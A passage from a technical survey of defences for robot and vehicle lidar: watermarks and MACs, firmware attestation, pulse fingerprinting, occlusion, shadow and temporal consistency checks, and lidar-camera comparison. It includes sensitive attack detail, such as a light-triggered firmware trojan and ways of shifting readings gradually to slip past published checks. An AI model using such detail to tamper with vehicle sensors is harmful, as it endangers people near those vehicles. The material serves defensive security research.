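Cube size also limits how small a shift the watermark can detect. The receiver assigns each point to the nearest permitted position, and these positions lie half a cube apart, so a shift of less than a quarter of a cube's width along each axis leaves the bits unchanged. With 8 cm cubes, a shift just under 2 cm goes undetected. Changalvala chose this tolerance so that the watermark would survive noise on the link, but it would let through nearly the whole 2 cm perturbation of the linear steering example. On a noiseless digital link, the receiver could require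 every point to lie exactly on a permitted position. The attacker would then have to move points to other permitted positions that carry the right bits. In Changalvala's tests, the bits followed a fixed, repeating sequence, which an attacker could learn and copy.

In *Securing LiDAR Communication through Watermark-based Tampering Detection*, Marazzi, Longari and colleagues (2024) derive the hidden bits from a secret key and the current time, so the bits are unpredictable and an old scan carries the wrong code. They divide space into slabs 10 cm thick along each of the three axes. Each slab carries one bit, depending on whether the average position of its points is in the upper or lower half of the slab. If the average is in the wrong half, the sensor moves some of the points by 5 cm. Empty slabs do not use up a bit, so an attacker who empties a slab or fills an empty one misaligns all the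 bits that follow. Marazzi and colleagues criticise the earlier scheme for not specifying how to treat empty cubes. If the receiver skips an empty cube along with its bits, an attacker can delete an object unnoticed.

In tests on KITTI, this watermark detected nearly 99% of inserted copies of objects and 64 of 68 removals, with no false alarms. On a laptop processor, embedding took an average of 39 milliseconds per scan and checking took 32. The KITTI lidar delivers a scan every 100 milliseconds, so the method keeps up, but it delays every scan's arrival at the steering.

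Marazzi and colleagues did not test small shifts across a whole scan. Such shifts would probably flip some bits, because many slabs have an average near the dividing line. However, an attacker who intercepts a scan can calculate the averages to read its bits without the key, and could then search for changes that leave every average in the same half. The researchers answer that each point belongs to three slabs, so moving it to suit one risks changing the bits of the others. This makes the search harder but gives a much weaker guarantee than a MAC.

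The researchers prefer watermarks to MACs because a watermark takes no extra bandwidth and shows which part of the scan changed. Both advantages are slight if each packet carries its own MAC tag, since the tags add only about 2% to the bandwidth and narrow a change down to a 5-degree section of the scan. A MAC also leaves the measured distances unchanged, whereas a watermark's 5 cm shift is larger than the VLP-16's stated accuracy. The researchers found that their watermarks hardly affected object detectors, but a steering network might still be affected. Watermarks are most useful in a system whose packet format has no room for a tag.

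Neither a MAC nor a watermark helps if the distances are already false when the sensor protects them. Changalvala states that his method cannot detect attacks on the lidar's light. A signed packet is still authentic even if the sensor was deceived or is running malicious firmware.

### Verifying the sensor's own software

Sensor makers can protect firmware by signing it with a private key. The sensor uses the matching public key to verify an update before installing it. Secure boot repeats the verification each time the sensor starts. A small program in permanent memory verifies the next piece of software before running it, and that piece verifies the one after it.

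Runtime attestation lets the vehicle's computer check the sensor's software while the sensor is running. The computer sends a random number, and a protected part of the sensor combines it with a secret key and a fingerprint of the software in memory. The computer then compares the reply with the one that approved software would produce. Because the random number is new each time, malware can't pass the check by replaying an old reply.

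*Anywhere, Any-Stymie* (Hallyburton and Pajic, 2026) describes how malicious code can still get into a sensor. A vehicle's main computer typically has secure boot, but its sensors may lack both secure boot and signature checks, and attestation is not yet standard for sensors. If a supplier adds malware before the maker signs the firmware, the infected firmware will have a valid signature. Attestation will also miss the malware if the maker's list of approved software includes the infected version. Signatures often don't cover calibration tables and settings, which also affect the sensor's output. Someone who could edit a calibration table might add 2 cm to every distance measured by one laser without changing the signed code.

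Buyers can rarely inspect a lidar's firmware. Cadena 3's *Un laboratorio del gobierno de EE.UU. investiga el lidar chino* reports that Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has examined Chinese-made lidars for security risks, with funding from the vehicle industry. The laboratory would not comment. The report also says that in early 2024, autonomous vehicles with lidars from the Chinese maker Hesai stopped working for a day because the company had not properly accounted for the leap year. The fault was accidental, but malicious firmware could affect a whole fleet in the same way.

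### A lidar with a trojan

Hallyburton and Pajic built such a sensor by putting a trojan, malware that lies dormant until a signal activates it, into an Ouster OS1-128. Yahia and colleagues deceived the same model with mirrors. Ouster's engineers helped Hallyburton and Pajic modify the firmware in a closed test environment, so the experiment does not reveal a flaw in the lidars Ouster sells.

The lidar normally records the two strongest echoes of each pulse, and the trojan uses the gap between them as a signal. A handheld emitter sends extra light into the scene, and the gap, around 10 to 20 nanoseconds, encodes a symbol. The trojan reads one symbol per rotation and activates after four, or about 0.4 seconds. The emitter needs no careful aim, because reflections off walls and ceilings also work. It activated the trojan from 300 feet (about 90 m) and on a car passing at about 35 mph (56 km/h).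 Outdoors, ambient light occasionally set off the trojan.

The researchers then tested the malware on a tactical autonomous vehicle, a UGV that follows satellite-navigation waypoints and uses lidar and cameras to avoid obstacles. They triggered the malware from about 30 m away and demonstrated three effects, once each. When the malware stopped the lidar's output, the vehicle made an emergency stop, as it would for an ordinary fault. When it added false people in the vehicle's path, the vehicle took evasive action and then abandoned its mission. When it removed the readings from a traffic barrel, the vehicle drove into the barrel. The cameras were working throughout. The researchers did not examine how the driving software combined the sensors, and nothing suggests that the software used a steering network.

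The malware alters the points after the lidar has processed the echoes and before it sends the packets. Packet format and timing stayed normal while the barrel was missing from the data. Every packet would have passed a message authentication code (MAC) check, because the sensor itself would have computed the tags.

Malware that writes the lidar points can make them look right, so Hallyburton and Pajic put protecting the firmware first, attestation second, and consistency checks on the scan last. Their false person 2.0 m away had points 1.3 cm apart, which is in proportion to distance with the 2.3 cm spacing on real people at 3.7 m, so a check on point density would not have flagged it. If the lidar and a camera disagree, the robot may also be unable to tell which one is wrong.

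The ranking is a persuasive guide to where to spend money first, but it rests on an argument about what the malware controls. The only defence the researchers tested was the density comparison, and they say the attack has not defeated consistency checks. Matching the density of a person is also easier than making every reading agree with the robot's movement and with a camera that the malware cannot alter. A robot builder who buys lidars and cannot inspect their firmware may have only the lower-ranked checks available.

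### Authenticating the light

A laser can deceive a lidar even if the lidar's firmware is sound. To place a false point precisely, the attacker has to know when the lidar fires, and many lidars fire at regular intervals that an attacker can learn. If the lidar randomly varies each firing time by up to 100 nanoseconds, an attacker who relies on regular intervals gets points scattered over a depth of 15 m. Engineers introduced this pulse timing randomization to stop lidars from interfering with one another, and it also prevents a laser from creating a well-defined false object.

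In pulse fingerprinting, the lidar sends two pulses separated by a random interval, say 300 nanoseconds for one shot and 480 for the next, and accepts only echoes with the same interval. Some commercial lidars do this. An attacker can defeat it by flooding the receiver with pulses, because a stream with a pulse every 20 nanoseconds contains pairs at both of those intervals and many others.

Nonaka, Matsuno and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure dToF LiDAR SoC with Dual-Domain Fingerprinting and Event-Driven AFE Circuit*, present a lidar chip that also varies the relative strength of the two pulses. For each shot the lidar picks an interval Δt and a strength ratio r. It accepts a received pair, with measured values Δt′ and r′, only if

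|Δt′ − Δt| ≤ τ and |r′ − r| ≤ ε

where τ and ε are the permitted errors. Distance and dark surfaces weaken both pulses by the same factor, so the ratio survives the trip as long as the receiver isn't saturated. An attacker now has to match two random values at once.

The researchers ran a flooding attack against their prototype while it measured the distance to a pedestrian 40 m away. Every measurement failed without fingerprinting, but 73% succeeded with it, enough for the pedestrian to reappear in the point cloud. When there was no attack, all measurements succeeded with or without fingerprinting.

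The chip has yet to produce and verify random pulse pairs in a single shot. The researchers instead scanned the scene twice under attack, using a different laser strength each time, and applied the strength check to the recordings afterwards. They tested only indoors and against one kind of attack. They also acknowledge that stopping an attacker who relays the lidar's own pulses would require a different defence, since the relayed pair keeps its interval and can keep its ratio. The 73% is the share of readings saved, so it is weak evidence of how reliably the sensor could raise an alarm, although a sudden rise in rejected pairs would be an obvious warning.

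### Recovering a jammed scan

One form of jamming floods a lidar until its distance readings become random. This is easy to notice, but the robot still has to steer. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (Yoshida, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes how to recover the real distances from data that lidars normally discard.

A lidar records how the returning light rises and falls over time, keeps the strongest peak and discards the rest. Under jamming, that peak usually comes from the attacker, but the recording often still contains the real echo. Many modern lidars fire several lasers at once. The attacker's beam is wider than the lidar, so all the receivers record the same false pulses at the same moment, while the real echoes depend on what each laser hits.

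In simulated attacks, subtracting the average of the simultaneous recordings restored fewer than half of the points. The researchers' neural network, PULSAR-Net, restored 83% to 90% when at least four lasers fired together. The researchers then jammed a lidar that outputs the full recordings, which they had built with a major manufacturer. With PULSAR-Net, an object detector found 92% of the vehicles that the attack had hidden when the lidar was stationary, and 73% when it was moving at up to 30.5 km/h.

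These results are for detecting cars, and nobody has fed the restored scans to a steering network. In the simulated tests, a restored point counted as correct if it was within 50 cm of its true distance, a tolerance many times larger than the perturbations that misled Patel and colleagues' UGV. PULSAR-Net processed about 32 scans a second, which is fast enough for most lidars, but it ran on an RTX 5090, a powerful desktop graphics card that few small robots could carry. The researchers suggest running it only when a simpler detector reports jamming.

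Mirrors and specially shaped objects get past all of these defences. A mirror on a corridor wall returns the lidar's own pulses with the correct fingerprint, approved firmware measures them properly, and the packet leaves the sensor with a valid tag. The mirror creates a false opening in the wall, which can be detected only by examining the distances themselves or comparing them with other information.

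## Checking a scan for physical plausibility and continuity

A lidar beam normally stops at the first solid surface it meets, and from one scan to the next, surfaces either stay still or move at plausible speeds. A robot can check its scans for both properties using lidar data alone, whether the false readings come from a laser, malicious firmware or a forged message. Most published tests involve a laser that makes a self-driving car detect an object that isn't there.

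### A false obstacle with a wall behind it

Suppose a robot with a TiM571 lidar, which measures one distance every 0.33 degrees, faces a flat wall 5 m away. A real cardboard box 35 cm wide and 2 m ahead spans 10 degrees, so it blocks 30 beams, which all read about 2 m. The lidar receives nothing from the wall behind the box.

An attacker now imitates the box with a laser but lands false echoes on only 12 of the 30 beams. The other 18, or 60%, still read about 5 m, as if they had passed through a solid box. For the real box, that share is close to zero, so a check with a threshold of 20% flags the false one.

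If the attacker overwrites all 30 beams, the share drops to zero and the false box passes. This takes only 30 false points, and Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*, could reliably inject 200 into the scans of a VLP-16. In a 3D scan, 200 points are far too few to imitate a car properly, since a real car 5 to 8 m ahead has about 2,000 points in the KITTI recordings. This kind of check therefore protects a 2D lidar much less than a 3D one, assuming that a laser can reach the 2D lidar's beams as reliably.

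### CARLO

Sun and colleagues found that about 60 false points made three detectors report a car just ahead in more than 80% of trials. Detectors learn from many real cars that have few points because they are distant or partly hidden. The detectors still reported a car when the researchers moved the points of such a car to 5 to 8 m ahead, with nothing in front to hide the missing parts.

Their check, CARLO, takes the point cloud and the boxes that a detector has drawn around objects. For each box it looks at all the beams heading towards the box and computes

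g = points behind the box / all points on those beams

CARLO accepts the box if g is low and rejects it if g is high. Some values in between are ambiguous, mainly because of points on the ground. For those boxes, CARLO divides the space into cells 25 cm wide, traces each beam from the lidar to the point where it ended, and marks every cell along the way as empty. It then computes

f = empty cells in the box / all cells in the box

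A real car stops the beams at its near side, so most cells behind that side stay unmarked, whereas a thin scatter of false points lets most beams through. The threshold for f is midway between the values the researchers measured for real cars and for 600 simulated fakes. Computing g takes about 5 milliseconds per box and computing f takes about 100, but few boxes need the slower test, so the average is 8.5 milliseconds per car.

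On KITTI, fake cars with the full 200 points fooled the detectors more than 95% of the time without CARLO and less than 9.5% of the time with it. Averaged over fakes of all sizes, the attack success rate with CARLO was 5.5%. At least 99.5% of the boxes that CARLO rejected were fakes, and the rest were real cars at least 40 m away. The 99.5% figure is a poor guide to the false alarm rate in normal driving, because it depends on how common fakes are, and every test scan contained one.

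Sun and colleagues also tried to beat CARLO by placing the false points so that the detector would draw a smaller box, with less empty space in it. This failed, but their attack could only shift and rotate the points as a group, and they concede that a better attack might succeed. They estimate that with around 1,500 well-placed points a false car would be indistinguishable from a real one.

CARLO did much worse in a later test by a team that included two of its designers. In *ADoPT*, Cho, Cao and colleagues (2023) ran it on nuScenes, a collection of road recordings made with a 32-beam lidar, compared with KITTI's 64-beam lidar. CARLO flagged 47% of the clean scans and 48% of the scans with a false car, so its alarms barely distinguished the two. Cho and colleagues blame detectors that draw boxes too loosely or around nothing. Judging whole scans instead of single cars also makes the task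 harder, since one bad box may be enough to flag a scan.

### Teaching a detector about occlusion

Sun and colleagues' second defence, sequential view fusion, changes the detector itself. The defence first arranges the points as an image seen from the lidar, with one column per horizontal angle and one row per vertical angle. In this front view, a half-hidden car appears right beside the object hiding it. A network estimates the probability that each point belongs to a vehicle, and the detector receives the 3D points with those probabilities attached.

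Detectors built this way accepted only 2.3% of the false cars on average. The researchers had to retrain the detectors, whose scores on moderately difficult real cars fell by two to three points. The method suppresses false cars without alerting the vehicle to the attack.

The steering network on Fang and Choromanska's truck takes a depth map with the same layout as input, so it has the clues about occlusion but may not use them. Sun and colleagues tested two earlier designs that combined the front view with another view of the points, and false cars fooled both as often as they fooled an ordinary detector. The networks relied almost entirely on the other view.

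### Shadow-Catcher

CARLO's measurements suit cars, but when Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020) tried them on pedestrians in *Shadow-Catcher*, the values for real and fake pedestrians overlapped. A pedestrian's bounding box is so small that a few points fill most of it, leaving hardly any empty space to measure.

Shadow-Catcher looks at the ground behind the object instead. Seen from above, the shadow lies between two lines that run from the lidar past the outer corners of the object's box. Its length is

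l = d × h / (H − h)

where d is the distance to the far side of the object, h the object's height and H the lidar's. A crate 20 cm tall, with its far side 2 m from a lidar mounted at 50 cm, casts a shadow 1.3 m long. If the object is as tall as the lidar, the shadow has no end and the software has to cap it. On a small UGV with a low lidar, this would apply to most obstacles.

Shadow-Catcher searches the shadow for points up to 20 cm above the ground. Real shadows contain a few stray points, often near the edges, so it gives each point a weight

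w = exp(−(ln 2 / α) × (a + b))

where a runs from 0 just behind the object to 1 at the far end of the shadow, b runs from 0 on the centre line to 1 at the side, and α controls how quickly the weight falls. If w_far is the weight at a far corner, the score is

score = (average w − w_far) / (1 − w_far)

A score above 0.2 marks the shadow as suspicious.

Because the score is an average, a single stray point directly behind a real pedestrian can push it close to 1. An attacker could use this to make the vehicle ignore a real person. Shadow-Catcher therefore also counts the clusters of points in suspicious shadows and measures their density. Clusters were absent from 86% of the real shadows and 4% of the shadows behind false objects. A small classifier using these two measurements was right 96% of the time. An attacker would have had to inject at least 200 points to make an empty, genuine shadow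 look false.

Hau and colleagues tested the method on 600 KITTI scans, each with a false car, cyclist or pedestrian 5 to 8 m ahead. It detected 94% of the false objects, with a false alarm rate of 6.9% per object. The 120 KITTI scans that the researchers examined by hand had about five objects each. At that density, the first stage alone would flag about 30% of clean scans if errors were independent. The test used hand-labelled boxes, so it didn't include the loose boxes that Cho and colleagues blame for CARLO's errors.

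Shadow-Catcher takes 3 to 21 milliseconds per object on a desktop processor. It covers only the first 10 m, because ground points beyond that are so sparse that 200 false points can imitate both an object and its shadow. Most of the fake objects it missed were in places where the lidar had recorded no ground points. A 2D lidar that scans parallel to the floor records no ground points at all, so only walls and other objects behind a fake object could reveal it.

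### Deleting suspicious points

Software can also delete doubtful points without deciding whether there has been an attack. A common outlier filter computes each point's average distance to its nearest neighbours and deletes the point if that average is, say, two standard deviations above the mean for the scan. This removes isolated false points but leaves a dense false object in the scan, because its points have close neighbours. The filter can also delete real obstacles such as a chair leg 2 cm wide and 4 m away, because only about one beam of a TiM571 hits it.

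Smoothing replaces each reading with an average of its neighbours. If an attacker moves each reading by 2 cm in a direction unrelated to its neighbours', averaging five beams cuts the typical change to 0.9 cm. But an attacker who knows the filter can shift readings in blocks of five or more, so that much of the change survives. An earlier paper had proposed smoothing as a defence against specially shaped objects. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *An Online Defense against Object-Based LiDAR Attacks in Autonomous Driving*, note that it also makes detectors less precise on ordinary objects and doesn't stop attacks that use common items such as cardboard boxes.

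One defence deals with objects that hide a car from a detector, such as a box on the car's roof. The software removes the road surface from the scan and looks for a cluster of points in the lane ahead. If it finds a cluster where the detector reports nothing, the vehicle slows down and the software starts a search. It places three boxes inside the cluster, deletes the points in them, and runs the detector again. A learning algorithm adjusts the boxes based on the detector's confidence that a car is present. If the detector then reports a car, the software deletes the same regions from the next few scans. The vehicle stops or changes lane if the detector reports the car in enough of those scans.

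The search depends on a detector that outputs a car label and a confidence score, and a steering network outputs neither. A robot could delete a cluster and check whether the steering command changes, but deleting a real obstacle should change the command too, so the result would be hard to interpret.

Hau and Demetriou (2022), in *Using 3D Shadows to Detect Object Hiding Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, find hidden objects by searching for empty regions and working out what blocked the beams. The method doesn't depend on a detector noticing the object, but Zhang and colleagues report that it takes an average of 36.5 seconds per scene. A robot moving at 1 m/s would hit most obstacles before the check finished.

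### Comparing a scan with earlier ones

Comparing a scan with earlier ones can expose a false object that appears in only one scan. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (You, Hau and Demetriou, 2021) describes a check of this kind called 3D-TC2. A network called MotionNet uses the previous 20 scans to predict an overhead map of the current moment, divided into cells with labels such as vehicle, pedestrian or background. 3D-TC2 lays the detector's boxes over this map and finds the most common label in each box. If the detector reports a car where most cells are labelled background, the check flags the car as false.

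3D-TC2 detected more than 98% of false cars on nuScenes but only 47% to 57% of false pedestrians, depending on the detector. With one detector it caught 95% of false cyclists, but it would probably flag many real cyclists too, because on clean scans only about 1% of the cells inside that detector's nearby cyclist boxes carried the cyclist label. You et al. report a running time of 24 milliseconds per scan, which combines their own measurements with speeds that other papers reported for the networks.

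Cho and colleagues designed ADoPT, a check that doesn't need bounding boxes from an object detector. It fits a small neural network to each pair of consecutive scans to estimate how every point has moved. The fitting penalises different movements for neighbouring points on the same object, because false points would otherwise pull real ones towards them. ADoPT uses these estimates to project the last 10 scans onto the new one, groups all the points into clusters, and discards any cluster that contains a point from an earlier scan. It raises an alarm if enough remains.

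Cho and colleagues compared the three checks on nuScenes, with up to 200 false points per object. The table shows the percentage of scans flagged.

| Check | Clean scans | False car | False cyclist | False pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLO | 47.2 | 48.0 | 49.4 | 48.0 |
| 3D-TC2 with PointPillars | 20.7 | 98.6 | 95.0 | 56.9 |
| 3D-TC2 with SECOND | 19.6 | 98.3 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| ADoPT | 4.5 | 97.2 | 98.3 | 95.2 |

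With at most 64 false points per car, ADoPT flagged 85.4% of attacked scans and 9.3% of clean ones. But the researchers tuned the clustering separately for dense and sparse attacks, and a robot wouldn't know in advance which to expect. At 10 scans a second, even a 4.5% false alarm rate means 27 false alarms a minute.

ADoPT also takes 2.1 seconds on a desktop graphics card. At 1 m/s, the robot in the first example would have reached the false box before the alarm. A faster setting takes 0.7 seconds and keeps about 87% of the accuracy. Still, ADoPT suits a steering network better than the other checks do because it needs only the lidar points, so a UGV without an object detector could run it.

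### When the history is false too

In the tests of both 3D-TC2 and ADoPT, the attack lasted for a single scan and every earlier scan was clean. An attack that continues over several scans also puts false points into the history. When looking for false objects, ADoPT discards any cluster that contains an old point, so if it misses a false object once, the object's earlier points can hide it from then on. Cho and colleagues propose deleting false points as soon as ADoPT detects them, but this keeps the history clean only if ADoPT detects them in the first scan of the attack.

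*ATLAS*, by Zhang, Panse and colleagues (2026), presents a benchmark for longer attacks. The benchmark contains more than 460,000 point clouds based on Waymo's recordings of road traffic. Simulated attacks alternate with clean driving every 32 scans, or about 3.2 seconds. In the injection tests, a false car has 100–200, 300–500 or 500–1,000 points. In the removal tests, each scan on which the simulated laser fires successfully loses 90% to 100% of the points in a sector 10 to 60 degrees wide.

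The simulation keeps the false cars consistent with occlusion along each beam. It drops any false point that would lie behind a real surface, and a false point in front normally removes the real reading behind it. The strongest setting also gives the car enough points to look solid at 15 to 20 m, where real cars in KITTI average about 400 points. ATLAS doesn't test CARLO, Shadow-Catcher or ADoPT, but CARLO and Shadow-Catcher would find little in such a scan, since both look for points that a solid object should have blocked.

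The benchmark tests nine object detectors, four of which combine several scans. With the densest false cars fixed to one spot on the road, between 32% and 54% of the attacks succeeded, and the four multi-scan detectors did worst. Those four did better when the attack removed points from a 60-degree sector, missing the target 50% to 59% of the time, compared with 68% to 77% for the other five.

Zhang and colleagues also followed the attacks scan by scan. With points missing from a 40-degree sector, one detector with a memory of four scans missed its target about 47% of the time after one attacked scan and 90% after four. The miss rate fell to about 15% at the first clean scan, even though three of the four scans in memory were still false. The detector gives most weight to the current scan, so it recovers quickly, but a clean history doesn't protect it from the first false scan. A steering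 network with a memory would therefore still need a separate check.

The researchers then added a module that predicts which parts of the scene should be occupied and compares the prediction with each new scan before detection. Against an attack that removed a 60-degree sector, the module reduced the success rate from 87% to 82%. But attacks that injected false cars succeeded more often in five of the six settings. The researchers suspect the cause is a common training method in which software copies objects from one scan and pastes them into another without accounting for occlusion. This may teach detectors to accept objects in places where they could not plausibly be.

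The evidence is weaker for detecting removed objects. You et al. expect 3D-TC2 to notice an object that vanishes abruptly, but they didn't test it, and Cho et al. leave removal to future work. A robot in a corridor could flag a wide sector with no readings, since the walls should return something, but outdoors, open space can also leave a sector empty.

### Ordinary scenes that look like attacks

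The published tests of CARLO, Shadow-Catcher, 3D-TC2 and ADoPT all use recordings from cars on roads, and none gives separate results for glass, dust or vegetation. Based on the geometry, all three would probably cause false alarms. For example, a glass door might stand 2 m in front of the robot, with a wall 3 m behind the door. If 12 of 30 beams reflect off the glass and the other 18 pass through to the wall, the scan matches the false box in the first example. Dust and bushes also produce scattered near readings with a visible wall behind them, and a bush's leaves move in the wind.

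Raising the threshold from 20% to 70% would let the robot ignore the door, but it would also make the attack easier. At 20%, an attacker has to overwrite at least 24 of the 30 beams to pass the check, but at 70% nine are enough.

Sparse scans give fewer points to count on each obstacle. Neighbouring lasers on a VLP-16 are 2 degrees apart, or 21 cm at a distance of 6 m, so an obstacle 20 cm tall may appear in only one row of points or in none. A few added points can therefore look like an obstacle, and the loss of a few real ones can look like an attack.

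Comparing scans is harder when the robot turns. A robot that turns at 90 degrees a second rotates 6 degrees between scans at 15 scans a second, which shifts a point on a wall 5 m away by about 52 cm relative to the robot. The software has to subtract this movement, and a 10% error in the estimated rotation leaves about 5 cm unexplained. Even a perfect estimate doesn't help when the robot rounds a corner into a new corridor, because the corridor's real walls, like a false object, don't appear in earlier scans.

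### A shift of 2 cm

In the earlier example, the robot has a real box 2 m ahead and a wall at 5 m. If an attacker shortens every reading by 2 cm, the box appears at 1.98 m and the wall at 4.98 m. Because the angles don't change, every beam that hit the box still ends there. No points appear behind it, and its shadow keeps the same edges. CARLO's g is zero for both the clean and altered scans.

The altered scans are also consistent with one another. At 1 m/s and 15 scans a second, the robot approaches the wall by 6.7 cm per scan. The true distance falls from 5.00 to 4.93 m and the altered distance from 4.98 to 4.91 m, which is the same change. Only the first altered scan differs, with a drop of 8.7 cm. An attacker can avoid this larger drop by adding the 2 cm shift 1 mm per scan, which takes 20 scans, or 1.3 seconds.

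ADoPT wouldn't detect the sudden version either. Its setting for dense attacks clusters points up to 25 cm apart, so a wall that moves by 2 cm still merges with its own earlier points. The jagged pattern, in which neighbouring readings move in opposite directions, passes for the same reason and breaks no occlusion rule. It does make a flat wall look rougher, but whether a check can distinguish that roughness from normal scatter depends on the sensor and the number of beams. A uniform shift doesn't make the wall look rougher, so the robot needs another measurement of the wall's distance to detect it.

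## Comparing lidar with cameras and radar

Two cameras side by side can provide that other measurement. If the lidar scan shows a box 2 m ahead and the cameras show only a wall 5 m away, at least one of the sensors is wrong. This comparison works even if the attacker overwrites all 30 beams and so passes an occlusion check. It can also expose an object that has disappeared from the scan, as long as the cameras still record it.

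The robot can easily catch a 3 m error by comparing its lidar with its cameras. It can catch an error of a few centimetres only if the cameras are accurate enough and its builder has aligned them precisely enough with the lidar.

### How the comparison works

Suppose the robot carries a TiM571 with two forward-facing cameras mounted 12 cm apart just above it. Each camera has a focal length of 700 pixels and takes images 1,280 pixels wide, which gives it a horizontal field of view of about 85 degrees.

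The software first has to pair each scan with an image from the same moment. Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, give typical rates of 10 to 30 images and 10 to 20 scans a second, and say that cars align the two to within tens of milliseconds. A gap of 20 milliseconds matters little when a robot drives towards a wall at 1 m/s, because the wall gets only 2 cm closer. Turning matters more, as it does when comparing successive scans, because a turn at 90 degrees a second shifts a point 5 m away by 16 cm in the same time. The software can correct most of this shift using the wheel and inertial sensors.

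The next step is to work out where each lidar point falls in the image. Using the measured position and orientation of the lidar relative to the camera, the software converts the point into distances X to the right of the camera, Y below it and Z ahead of it. The point then falls on the pixel

u = f × X / Z + u₀, v = f × Y / Z + v₀

where f is the focal length in pixels and (u₀, v₀) is the centre of the image. About 255 of the TiM571's 810 beams fall within the image. The robot can't check the others without more cameras.

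The software then estimates the depth, or distance straight ahead, at each of those pixels. A nearby object appears at clearly different positions in the left and right images, and a distant one at almost the same position. Engineers call the difference in pixels the disparity, d. If b is the baseline, the distance between the cameras, then

z = f × b / d

A wall 5 m away has a disparity of 16.8 pixels on this robot, and a box 2 m away has a disparity of 42.

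A neural network can also estimate depth from a single image, but less accurately. In *Detecting and Identifying Optical Signal Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) put the error of one of the best such networks at around 9%, or 45 cm at 5 m. They chose stereo, the two-camera method, for their own check.

The residual for each beam is the lidar's depth minus the cameras' depth. For the false box, the lidar measures 2 m and the cameras measure 5 m, so the residual is −3 m. The software raises an alarm if enough residuals exceed a threshold in magnitude.

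### The error budget

To find the disparity, stereo software takes a small patch of the left image and searches the right image for the best match. A matching error of δ pixels changes the depth by about

δz = z² × δ / (f × b)

which follows from differentiating the formula for z. The error grows with the square of the distance. Calibration adds another error. If the lidar's true orientation differs from its measured orientation by half a degree, every point lands slightly to one side of where it should. The table shows both errors for this robot, with a matching error of a quarter of a pixel.

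| Distance | Stereo depth error | Sideways displacement from a 0.5-degree calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0.3 cm | 0.9 cm |
| 2 m | 1.2 cm | 1.7 cm |
| 5 m | 7.4 cm | 4.4 cm |
| 10 m | 30 cm | 9 cm |
| 20 m | 1.2 m | 17 cm |

The sideways displacement hardly matters on a wall that faces the robot, because neighbouring pixels there have nearly the same depth. In a corridor it can matter more than the stereo error. If the side wall is 1 m to the robot's right, a beam that hits the wall 5 m ahead points 11.3 degrees to the right. Moving that point half a degree towards the centre of the image puts it on a part of the wall 5.24 m ahead. The residual is then 24 cm, even though nobody has attacked either sensor. At the edge of a real box, half a degree covers one or two beams, which may be compared with the wall 3 m behind the box.

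The two cameras also have to stay aligned with each other. If a knock turns one by 0.1 degrees, every disparity changes by about 1.2 pixels, which adds an error of about 36 cm at 5 m. For *CARD*, Elazab, Neuhaus and colleagues (2026) recorded stereo images and lidar scans from a Porsche on rough roads, and calibrated all the sensors together three times on each recording day. Few working robots are calibrated that often. The team also decided against using stereo to confirm their lidar data, because stereo can miss fine road geometry, especially at long range. A robot that accepted lidar readings only when stereo agreed might therefore reject correct readings of a bump.

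At 5 m, the stereo error and the lidar's 2 cm of scatter combine to about 7.7 cm. If the errors follow a normal distribution, a threshold of three times that, or 23 cm, will flag about 0.3% of clean beams, which is roughly two beams in every three scans. Requiring several neighbouring beams to exceed the threshold would remove many of these false alarms. Few additional false objects would be missed, since a false object usually covers many neighbouring beams. The threshold also has to grow with distance, because a fixed 23 cm would flag more than 40% of clean beams at 10 m.

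At 5 m, a 2 cm shift on one lidar beam is far too small to distinguish from the stereo error. At 1 m the stereo error is only 3 mm, but the TiM571 lidar's systematic error, typically up to 60 mm, would still hide the shift.

### A check on raw depths

Zhang and colleagues tested a check of this kind on KITTI's recordings from a car. They used a neural network called PSMNet to compute disparities from the images, and converted the lidar's depths into disparities so that both were in pixels. A pixel counts as inconsistent if the two values differ by more than 3 pixels and by more than 5%. The check raises an alarm if too large a share of the pixels with a lidar reading are inconsistent.

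The researchers set the threshold using clean scenes. For a 1% false alarm rate, for example, they chose the value that 1% of those scenes exceeded. The share of inconsistent pixels was below 20% in most clean scenes and above 25% in most attacked ones.

The researchers simulated the attacks by adding a false obstacle 2.5 m wide and 1.5 m high to the lidar data, 6 to 10 m ahead of the vehicle, or by laying a bright spot of laser light over a camera image. They tried every combination of attacked sensors. With a 1% false alarm rate, the check detected 99.9% of the attacks on average, including all of those on the lidar alone.

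The false obstacle was wider than most cars, which may have made it easier to detect. In a separate test, the detection rate approached 100% for obstacles at least 1.5 m wide and was lower for narrower ones. The 1% false alarm rate was set in advance, so it doesn't show how often the check would raise false alarms on new roads.

The method would need to be adapted for a small robot. The 35 cm box in the earlier example covers 30 of the 255 beams within the image, so it can raise the share of inconsistent readings by at most 12 percentage points. If that share varies between 0 and 20% on clean scans, as it mostly did on KITTI, the box could go unnoticed. Looking for a cluster of inconsistent beams would work better. The 3-pixel margin is also wide for cameras this close together. An attacker could make a surface appear 13 cm closer at 2 m, or 76 cm closer at 5 m, without making any pixel inconsistent.

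The check skips any pixel without a lidar reading, so it has nothing to compare when an attacker removes an obstacle and leaves a gap in the scan. The robot could count a gap as inconsistent wherever the cameras show a nearby surface, but this would cause some false alarms because very dark or shiny surfaces can also leave gaps.

Stereo cameras can fail too, because they need visible texture to match between images. A plain white corridor wall may have none, and none is visible in the dark unless the robot carries a light.

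### Comparing objects and features

Software can also compare the objects detected in each sensor's data. As a baseline, Zhang and colleagues ran one object detector on the lidar data and another on the images, then looked for mismatches. This check caught only 60% to 65% of the attacks on the lidar and two cameras, depending on how closely the objects had to overlap. They explain that it tends to fail when an attack doesn't cover an important object. This is a serious weakness for a UGV with a steering network, because a false wall can change the steering even though car and pedestrian detectors have no label for walls.

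LIFE, a defence for self-driving cars that Liu and Park published in 2021, compares both detected objects and raw data from cameras and lidar. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) describe how it works in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*. LIFE matches the objects that the camera and lidar detectors find. It also checks distinctive points in the stereo images against the lidar's depths. A learned model then predicts what the sensors should record, and LIFE compares the prediction with the actual data. Liu and Park tested LIFE on false points placed without regard to the camera image, and Hallyburton and colleagues consider it well suited to detecting them. Liu and Park acknowledge that LIFE can miss false objects when most of the injected points are behind or very close to real ones.

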